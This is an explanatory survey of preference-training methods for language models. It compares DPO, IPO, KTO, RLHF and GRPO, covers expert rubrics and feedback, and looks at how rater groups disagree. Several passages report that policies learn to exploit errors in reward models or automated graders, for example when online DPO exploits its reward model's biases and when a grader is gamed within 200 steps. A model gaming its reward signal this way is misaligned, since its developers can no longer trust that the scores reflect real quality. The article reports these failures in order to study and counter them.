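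Iterative DPO does much worse than offline DPO when the reward model is poor. When Zhang and colleagues flipped each preference with a probability of 45%, iterative DPO's average win rate fell to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. Each round treated the reward model's mistakes as certain and trained the policy to repeat them. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline DPO did better even without added noise. Offline DPO's score rose by about 0.6 within 200 steps and held, while online DPO's stayed within 0.2 of its starting point. The researchers attribute the gap to online DPO's repeated optimization against an outside reward model, which let the policy exploit that model's biases.

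How iterative DPO labels new pairs also matters when raters disagree. In the 60/40 example, the reward model labels the warm response the winner whenever the policy samples both responses, so a 60/40 split among people becomes a 100/0 split in the new data. Repeated rounds would then push the probability of the warm response toward 1 at any β, as unanimous votes would. Offline DPO on the original votes stops at 0.94 when β is 0.1, and so would DP3O, because its softened labels still average 60/40.

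### What each method costs

Generating new responses is usually the most compute-intensive part of online training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, offline DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O took 1.55 and iterative DPO took 2.67. Li's form of GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters and needed two processors instead of one. At 0.5 billion parameters, it used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods and scored slightly lower.

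Memory is the other large requirement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts three models for online DPO, compared with four for PPO and two for DPO, IPO and KTO. It also lists two for GRPO, but that count leaves out the reward model, which GRPO needs unless a program can check the answers.

Online training doesn't necessarily require more human labels, since a reward model can score responses to any number of new prompts. KTO can use the cheapest labels but has more settings to choose. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) counts three settings for KTO (β and the weights for good and bad examples) and one for IPO.

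IPO is not easy to tune, even though it has only one setting. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained Zephyr-7B on human preferences and measured it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10. The model scored 6.75 before preference training. With default settings, DPO left it at 6.72 and IPO lowered it to 5.48. Tuning β, with the same loss and data, raised the scores to 7.18 for DPO and 7.11 for IPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that IPO is also more sensitive than DPO to how developers choose the preference pairs.

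DPO's loss can mislead developers during tuning because it depends on β multiplied by the change in log-ratio, so a run with half the β and twice the change has the same loss. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), two runs had loss curves that matched to the third decimal place, but one had moved more than three times as far from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. Developers therefore need to track KL divergence directly.

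| Method | Feedback needed | Separate reward model | Usual use | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Comparisons for the reward model, plus prompts | Yes | Online | The policy exploits errors in the reward model |
| DPO | Preference pairs | No | Offline; also iterative or online | Preferred responses can become less likely, and unrated ones more likely |
| IPO | Preference pairs | No | Offline; also online | Training can stop before the preferred response becomes the likelier one |
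| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | No | Offline | With equal weights, it pushes toward the majority's choice and ignores the size of the minority |

### Why the rankings are hard to trust

Devanathan and colleagues' results show that a benchmark can easily measure tuning effort instead of the method. Before tuning, DPO looked far better than IPO. Li gave both the same setting of 0.1, although IPO's τ and DPO's β are in different units. Janiak and colleagues took most of their PPO settings from earlier work and tuned only the KL penalty. Even a fixed tuning budget for every algorithm, as in the Google benchmark, favors algorithms that work well with few trials.

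Length is a second problem, because people and automated judges often favor longer answers. In Zhang and colleagues' AlpacaEval tests with Llama-3-8B, DPO led SLiC-HF, an earlier offline method, by 1.8 points in raw win rate and 5.9 points in length-adjusted win rate. Janiak and colleagues found that DPO's long responses offered more constructive alternatives to harmful requests but included too much when the request was harmless.

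Automated judges add their own errors. Spangher and colleagues estimated that theirs was right 70% of the time, and they used it on only 200 prompts per model. Karouzos and colleagues' judge agreed with people 62–80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, but it missed serious repetition across summaries. After training on synthetic preferences, about 10% of the model's news summaries followed the same template, starting with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. The judge still gave the model high win rates because it assessed one summary at a time, and each read well.

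Random variation and answer format can also change a ranking. Li found that a software default had fed the data in the same order in every supposedly independent run, which hid the variation between them. After the fix, two DPO runs of the 3-billion-parameter model differed by 4 points. Before any training, that model answered 63% of the problems correctly under lenient marking but 11% when the answer had to appear in the required format, so the benchmark partly measured formatting.

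None of these benchmarks includes separate results for groups of raters who disagree. A win rate from a single judge would be the same whether a method worked moderately well for all 100 raters or worked for 60 and failed the other 40.

### What developers use

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method for preference training, citing work from 2024. Published recipes often combine it with other methods. For Llama 3, Meta ran several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, collecting new human preferences as the model improved (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

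Reinforcement learning became popular again in 2025, often without human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO, with programs that checked answers to math problems and ran tests on code. It still used reward models trained on preferences to score general helpfulness and harmlessness. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Many of its DPO pairs combined a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, so no person had to choose between them.

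Automatic checks have therefore replaced human preferences mainly where a program can tell whether an answer is right. A program can't check whether the panicked speaker needed reassurance or blunt advice, so for requests like that developers still depend on people's judgments, or on models that stand in for them.

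## What changes when the feedback comes from experts?

Developers who hire physicians, lawyers or teachers to give feedback still use DPO, reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, because expert feedback is not itself a training algorithm. But experts may judge differently from other raters, and their time is expensive, so developers look for ways to learn more from each judgment.

| What experts supply | How training uses it |
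|---|---|
| Choices between responses | As preference pairs for DPO or a reward model |
| Written scoring criteria, called a rubric | Another model checks each response against the criteria, and the score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning |
| Written comments on responses | Developers use the comments to correct an automated grader, which supplies the reward |
| Corrected demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers |

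### Experts' choices as preference pairs

The simplest change is to replace ordinary raters with experts. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) collected expert choices during the normal grading of a university probability course with about 300 students a term. For each student's answer, a teaching assistant saw two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the course's own feedback. The teaching assistant could send either comment, edit it or write a new one. Sending a suggestion unchanged produced one preference pair. Editing or rewriting produced two, with the teaching assistant's text preferred to each suggestion. After each assignment, the researchers ran DPO on these pairs, about 1,400 on average, and used the new model for the next assignment.

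In a blind test, ten current and former members of the course staff preferred the DPO model's comments in 56.8% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 40.2%. In live grading, the assistants most often wrote their own comments, doing so 49% to 71% of the time on the four assignments without technical faults. Three of those assignments offered both models' comments, and on all three the assistants chose the DPO model's more often than GPT-4o's, by 1.5 to 13.7 percentage points. Only one assistant graded each problem, so personal taste may explain part of these margins.

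Paying for experts makes more sense if they choose differently from other people. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,034 medical questions from public datasets in which ordinary users had chosen between two responses. Three physicians then judged each pair, and they matched the users' choices only 60–64% of the time. But all three physicians agreed with each other on only 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two picked at random would agree about 70% of the time, close to the rate among InstructGPT's contractors.

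### Turning a rubric into a reward

A preference pair doesn't record why one answer was better. A rubric lists the criteria for answering a particular question well, and a grader marks each one as met or not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these marks into a reward with a weighted average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

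One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of chemical quantity). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table applies a shortened version of this question's rubric to three invented responses.

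| Criterion | Weight | Gives all 780 mEq | Gives 150 mEq, no explanation | Gives 150 mEq, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
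| Notes that so large a base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Reward (total ÷ 5.3)** | | **0.32** | **0.36** | **0.94** |

The third response clearly scores highest. But the response that recommends the dangerous full dose scores only 0.04 less than the one that gives the correct dose without an explanation, because points for correct arithmetic partly offset the harmful recommendation. Giving the dose a larger weight would fix this example, but someone would have to foresee the problem for every question.

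Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge model the whole rubric and having it give one overall score from 1 to 10. A single failure can then determine the score. This version did best overall in their tests. In both versions, GRPO trains the policy on the judge's scores as it would on a reward model's.

### How much the experts contribute to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

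| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating as reward | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote after reading a reference answer. Rubrics the model wrote without that answer led to a score about 4 points lower. Experts may therefore contribute more by establishing what a good answer contains than by writing the criteria. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favors models trained on rubrics. In a separate experiment with science questions, training on rubrics beat training on the judge's overall rating by a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, compared with up to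 31% on HealthBench.

Imitating expert answers did worst. Lyu and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote to satisfy HealthBench's rubrics. The model improved on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on new ones.

Lyu and colleagues then had physicians review every rubric. For each question, GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria based on the question, two responses and the majority choice of the three physicians. One physician marked errors, vague wording and omissions, and a second checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round, and none needed more than three. The project used 632 hours of physician time at $24 an hour, or about $15,000. That comes to less than five and a half minutes per question, which is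 little time for two physicians to check up to 20 criteria.

To cover more questions, the researchers worked with physicians to condense recurring criteria into 119 general principles. One principle recommends calm language and ordered next steps for situations that may become emergencies. GPT-5.1 used these principles to write new rubrics for the original questions and for 16,872 others. The table shows the results of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on each set.

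| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Separate test of medical safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| The same, plus 16,872 questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Training on the unrevised rubric drafts raised scores by 16.0 points on the hard questions, compared with 17.7 for the physician-revised rubrics, and by 6.3 points on all questions, compared with 10.4. The drafts also led to better results on the safety test. However, they already used expert judgment, because GPT-5.1 was told which response the physicians preferred. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on rubrics drafted from the users' choices, which would show whether that mattered.

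### Rubrics or comparisons?

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts should write and apply criteria or simply choose between drafts, using 51 practicing lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. The lawyers alternated between comparing drafts and scoring them against expert-written rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write excellent, good or intermediate drafts, so the researchers knew the intended order of quality.

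When the lawyers compared two drafts, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored drafts with rubrics, that draft got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling all the judgments on each task widened the gap. The correlation with the intended ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. On about three quarters of the rubric criteria, drafts of different quality earned the same points. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring with a rubric took 4.7.

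Much of the advantage of comparisons may come from length, because the better drafts tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker drafts to reverse which draft in each pair was longer, then collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the amount by which the lawyers' preference for the better draft exceeded chance. A longer legal analysis may be better if it covers more possibilities, but a model trained with DPO on these choices could learn to write at length whether or not the extra text helped.

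Yang and colleagues trained no model, so their results don't show that comparisons are better for training. Their results also don't contradict the medical ones. The drafts in their study all came from one strong model and differed in qualities such as depth and judgment, which a checklist may miss. The medical experiments started with much weaker models, which probably had more to gain from covering the basics.

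### Comments that correct a grader

A policy can learn to exploit an automated grader, just as it can exploit a reward model. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written comments can correct the grader during training. They trained a policy against the grader, collected comments on the policy's latest responses, updated the grader and resumed training. A stronger model stood in for the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5.

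They compared the results with training directly on the stronger model's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. Fine-tuning the grader on the comments achieved about 80% of the improvement from direct training for stories, with up to 20 times fewer judgments, and all of it for experiment plans, with 10 times fewer. Turning the comments into a rubric in the grader's instructions achieved only about 35% for both, which for the plans was no better than using the original grader.

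The comments made a large difference. A grader trained only on numerical scores became exploitable within 200 training steps after every update. A grader trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both, so a human expert might not need to give scores.

The method still needs many comments. Even the smallest fine-tuning setup for stories began with 3,000 judgments and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take a human expert 500 hours, and a person might apply standards less consistently than a model over that time.

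### When to correct the demonstrations instead

Experts can be wrong too, especially on problems at the limit of their knowledge, where they may write flawed demonstrations and choose the wrong response in comparisons. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) propose using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations, instead of using DPO to train on the comparisons.

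In one method, developers split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each. Each model then answers the prompts from the other half, so it can't repeat answers it has memorized. A rater compares each new answer with the original demonstration. If the rater prefers the new answer, it can replace the original, but developers replace at most 10–15% of the dataset per round. They then fine-tune a fresh model on the revised data and repeat the process.

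Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt first used small models as unreliable raters, on math problems, database code and safe instruction-following. DPO brought little or no improvement, while correcting the demonstrations kept helping. The model trained with DPO learned the raters' mistakes when β was small, and when β was large it stayed too close to a starting model that had already learned mistakes from the demonstrations. Correcting the demonstrations avoids both problems because each round restarts from the pretrained model.

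They also tested the method with crowd workers, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and at most a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method called a random forest, described a natural forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker chose the model's correct explanation to replace it. Over two rounds, the corrected demonstrations improved the model more than DPO did.

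When Ye and colleagues instead used comparisons that were always right, DPO improved the model too. When they also used good demonstrations, DPO made the corrections unnecessary. The small models and hurried workers weren't experts, and the researchers didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model. Their results suggest that a physician who reliably recognizes the better answer can supply pairs for DPO, while a specialist who often can't may help more by choosing replacements for bad examples.

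### When experts disagree

Suppose every question in *ClinAlign* has one better answer, all the questions are equally hard, and people make mistakes independently. Each physician must then be right about 82% of the time for three to agree 55.2% of the time, and a majority vote of the three would be right about 91% of the time. The 60–64% match with users implies that each user is right roughly 69% of the time, so five users voting together would do about as well as one physician. But users may share the same medical misconceptions, and more votes wouldn't correct those.

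The calculation doesn't work if physicians disagree because they value different things, such as thoroughness or brevity. For the 44.8% of questions where physicians split two to one, GPT-5.1 drafted the rubric from the majority's choice, so the third physician's preference did not directly influence it.

Experts can also find it hard to state their own standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. With no information about the expert, Llama-3.1-8B predicted one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. The researchers then edited the model's parameters to add information about each expert. For seven of the nine, the model was less accurate when the added information included both the expert's background and their stated criteria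 than when it included the background alone.

The experts wrote these criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing. Their standards may also have changed. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The study is small and used only one base model, but it suggests a limit to rubrics, since experts may sincerely describe criteria that don't match their own scores.

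### When expertise should count for more

How to treat a dissenting expert depends on what developers want from raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide how a system behaves, as representatives of the public.

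| Role | Whom to choose | How to treat disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | As error | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error, which a majority vote can reduce | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As information about how views are divided | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
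| Authority | A random, representative group | As a dispute to settle fairly | Should a chatbot take a position on a political controversy? |

Professional knowledge is a good reason to give someone's judgment more weight on a question of fact. A physician is more likely than a layperson to know that 780 mEq is too much to give at once. On a political controversy, a specialist can explain the facts and consequences, but knowing them doesn't make the specialist a representative of the public. When the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment, outside expertise matters only if the designers want to follow it. The teaching assistants in the probability course had a different basis for deciding, because they were responsible for the comments their students received.

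A single choice often mixes these questions. In the panicked speaker's case, a psychologist may know which response is more likely to calm someone down, but that doesn't show that the 40 raters who wanted blunt advice were wrong about what they wanted. A physician who prefers one answer about chest pain may be reacting to its accuracy, its tone or its length. The preference pair doesn't record the reason, so a preference about tone or length counts as expert judgment just as much as one about accuracy.

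Coyne recommends separating such questions and choosing raters for each one. This is easier with rubrics than with comparisons, even though the lawyers' rubrics were worse at identifying the better draft. Physicians could set the criteria for a safe dose, while patients judge whether the explanation is clear and considerate. Someone would still have to decide how much each criterion counts. The researchers chose the weights in the bicarbonate example, and no medical fact determines exactly how many points a clear explanation is worth compared with a correct calculation.

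Coyne also warns that developers may present a system as reflecting independent judgment while keeping control of the important choices. The raters can then appear responsible for harm. A developer who advertises physicians' approval should therefore state clearly which decisions the physicians made.

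## Do groups of raters differ enough to change the model?

Physicians and ordinary users chose differently on more than a third of the medical questions in *ClinAlign*, but physicians know more medicine. When men and women or liberals and conservatives disagree about a response, neither group can claim to be right because of that kind of expertise. In the most direct experiment on such groups, training on one group's ratings changed the model, but only slightly. Most of the disagreement was probably between people in the same group.

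### How 1,095 people rated the same responses

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people recruited online, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

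The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filters wrote the responses, sometimes instructed to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants rated responses drawn at random from the same set of 1,761, so differences between groups couldn't come from asking about different subjects.

About three people rated each response, and their ratings on any given quality differed about 85% of the time. That figure overstates the conflict because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings.

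The researchers then estimated how ratings varied with gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country, holding the other characteristics constant. They found seven significant differences. The last column of the table shows each one as a share of people, for a response on which the comparison group splits evenly.

| Quality | Group | Compared with | Odds of a higher rating | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group agree |
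|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 18% lower | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | 21% lower | 44% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives | Liberals | 28% higher | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 27% higher | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black | White | 58% higher | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Black | White | 44% higher | 59% |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 41% lower | 37% |

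The abstract gives the conservatives' figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity. It also says men rated responses "18% less toxic", which makes a gap of about 5 percentage points sound larger. American and German participants didn't differ significantly on any quality.

The analysis tested 70 differences, so chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the usual 5% threshold. All seven significant differences have p-values of about 0.01 or less, so it is unlikely that most of them are due to chance.

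### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used these ratings in four experiments, each on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity and emotional awareness, each from 0 to 1. Its scores matched those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses.

In the first experiment, the researchers used DPO to train one copy of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on an equal number of men's. The copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings gave scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on White raters' feedback gave scores 0.046 higher than training on Black raters' feedback. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the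 difference between using women's and men's ratings.

These results don't show that White or liberal raters give better training feedback, because the scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness. Black participants had found more of the original responses emotionally aware than White participants did, and they might prefer the model trained on their own ratings. The experiment didn't test this directly by asking each group to judge the models.

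The differences in the table can't fully explain the effects on the models either. If Black raters had simply scored every response a point higher, their preference pairs for DPO would have been the same. If the training effect is real, the groups must also have ordered some responses differently.

The training sets were small, too. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by ethnicity used at most 690 ratings from each group.

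### Keeping or merging conflicting ratings

The second and third experiments varied how Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings before DPO training.

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, merged into three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, merged into two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
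| Majority rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging the ratings worked about as well, even though it also erases disagreement. Majority voting also produced a smaller dataset, with one label for each of the 1,761 responses instead of 5,475 ratings.

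Majority voting may have done badly simply because three raters with five options often choose three different ones, and the researchers broke such ties at random. That would explain why the majority rating did little better than one randomly chosen rater.

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on the two-point version. However, all participants used the five-point scale, and the researchers created the two-point version afterwards by merging categories and dropping neutral ratings. The result therefore measures the information lost by merging, and people given only two options might answer differently.

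Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents the minority better. A model can be trained with DPO on every vote and still rarely give the minority the response they preferred, as in the panicked speaker's case.

The fourth experiment trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while the changes with GRPO were only 0.020 and 0.029. This is weak evidence against GRPO in general, because people had rated only the original responses, not the new ones that must be scored during GRPO training. The experiment is more informative about combining goals. DPO trained on toxicity alone lowered it by 0.243, so adding the second goal reduced that improvement by about a third, and it did not significantly raise emotional awareness compared with training on toxicity alone.

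These results all come from gender-related prompts and fairly small models without safety filters. Larger models that have already had safety training may have less toxicity to remove, and the differences between groups may be larger or smaller on other subjects.

### Datasets that record who chose what

Most preference data can't show whether groups differ. The major public datasets either have one rater per example or merge several people's answers into one label, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. A few newer datasets keep each person's answers and information about that person.

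Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The US and UK samples roughly match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Some conversations were about topics that mattered to the participants or that people around them would argue about. Participants scored responses on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". They all read English, and the sample still leans White, Western and educated.

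Nearly everyone wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model's values mattered. Those scores averaged 54 and varied widely. People's survey answers about what was important only weakly predicted their reasons for choosing a response, so a questionnaire about values is a poor substitute for judgments of actual responses.

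PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and their backgrounds had some influence on which topics they raised. This makes the dataset realistic but complicates comparisons between groups, because participants rated different responses. If older people score models lower, they may be stricter, or they may have asked harder questions.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced another dataset, Community Alignment, and addressed the lack of variety in the responses raters are given. In a study of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models did. If every model reassures the panicked speaker, the 40 people who want blunt advice must choose between two reassuring answers, and their choices won't show what they wanted. Recruiting a more diverse group of raters wouldn't help unless the responses also became more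 varied.

OpenAI's *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) records people's reasons as well as their choices. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The released data include about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the answer should contain no religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context.

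The full version keeps such conflicts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. When they tested both versions on new responses, individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched about 75% of the pairwise results in the crowd's averaged ranking. Averages are easier to predict because individual differences cancel out, so a method can match the crowd well and still often be wrong about individuals.

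OpenAI first used the participants' rankings to revise its Model Spec. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked responses according to the Spec. The project focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Other researchers have since used the individual rankings. For example, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) used them to test training methods as voting rules in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*.

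### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can make people look more divided than they are. One person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya left British rule, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia, even though each might accept the other's answer.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues such as language, religion and work. Each prompt had three responses, which three raters marked as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, so a method that keeps only the most popular one would discard another that most raters accepted.

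Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore isn't evidence that the approved responses reflect distinct cultural perspectives, although some participants' written reasons suggest that they do. The sample was also too small to compare ethnic groups.

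The study provides evidence that raters may often find the response they reject in a preference pair acceptable. In 70% of their judgments, participants accepted more than one response to the same prompt. A model that sometimes gives blunt advice does little harm to the 60 people who prefer reassurance if they also find blunt advice acceptable, but it does real harm if they find it hurtful.

### Noise, groups and individuals

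Raters can disagree because someone made a mistake, because their groups tend to see things differently, or because individuals within a group differ. Mistakes seem to account for a minority of cases. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found that raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

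The differences that Ali and colleagues measured suggest that group membership explains little of the rest of the disagreement. If 50% of women and 45% of men consider a response toxic, two randomly chosen women would disagree about it 50% of the time, two men 49.5%, and a woman and a man 50%. The largest gap they found was between age groups on helpfulness, and even there two people in their fifties would disagree 47% of the time. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

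But these are average differences over many responses. If men objected more to some responses and women to others, the two groups could have the same average and still disagree sharply about particular responses. Detecting this requires many raters from each group for the same response. Ali and colleagues had about three raters per response in total, and CoVal had about 17 per prompt, including only a few from any country except the US.

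A study designed to separate the three sources would need to do several things:

- Ask the same people to judge the same responses again some weeks later. Changed answers give an estimate of noise, though some people will really have changed their minds.
- Have large numbers from each group judge identical responses, then check whether members of a group agree more than members of randomly assembled groups of the same size.
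- Collect reasons, which can distinguish a misread prompt from a considered objection.

If raters still disagree when they rate the same items again, but the disagreement doesn't follow group lines, it is between individuals. Methods that protect the worst-served group would do little about it, because they can only help groups that someone has identified.

Small differences between groups can still matter, because training can magnify them. Suppose one group splits 50/50 over the panicked speaker and another prefers the warm response 55/45. If the model gives the warm response with probability 0.20 before training, DPO's best policy at β = 0.1 would give it with probability 0.20 if trained on the first group and 0.65 if trained on the second. At β = 1, the probabilities would be 0.20 and 0.23.

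## Whose view wins when raters disagree?

When raters choose between only two responses, the larger group's choice usually gains probability. With three or more, different reasonable ways of combining people's rankings can pick different winners. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, compares these voting rules. RLHF, DPO, IPO and KTO each implicitly apply one, because their loss functions determine how conflicting votes combine.

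### Reward models rank responses by Borda score

A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that RLHF's reward model ranks responses by Borda score. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can give every response any score, but it doesn't assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

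The proof takes a few lines. Let p(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and let r be the scores that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

where z is a randomly drawn alternative. The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win rate, even if it gets individual matchups wrong. Now define f(t) as the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function always rises with t, and Borda(y) = f(r(y)), so a response has a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

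Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on rating players from tournament results in the 1920s. The theorem requires a finite best fit, which may not exist if some raters' votes are unanimous. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee one by adding a small penalty on large scores.

The best policies under RLHF, DPO and IPO all give the largest relative increase in probability to the response with the highest Borda score. This holds for DPO because its best policy is the same as RLHF's, and for IPO because it uses the average win rate as its reward. The parameter β or τ controls how much the probabilities change but not which response gains most.

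### A majority's favorite can lose

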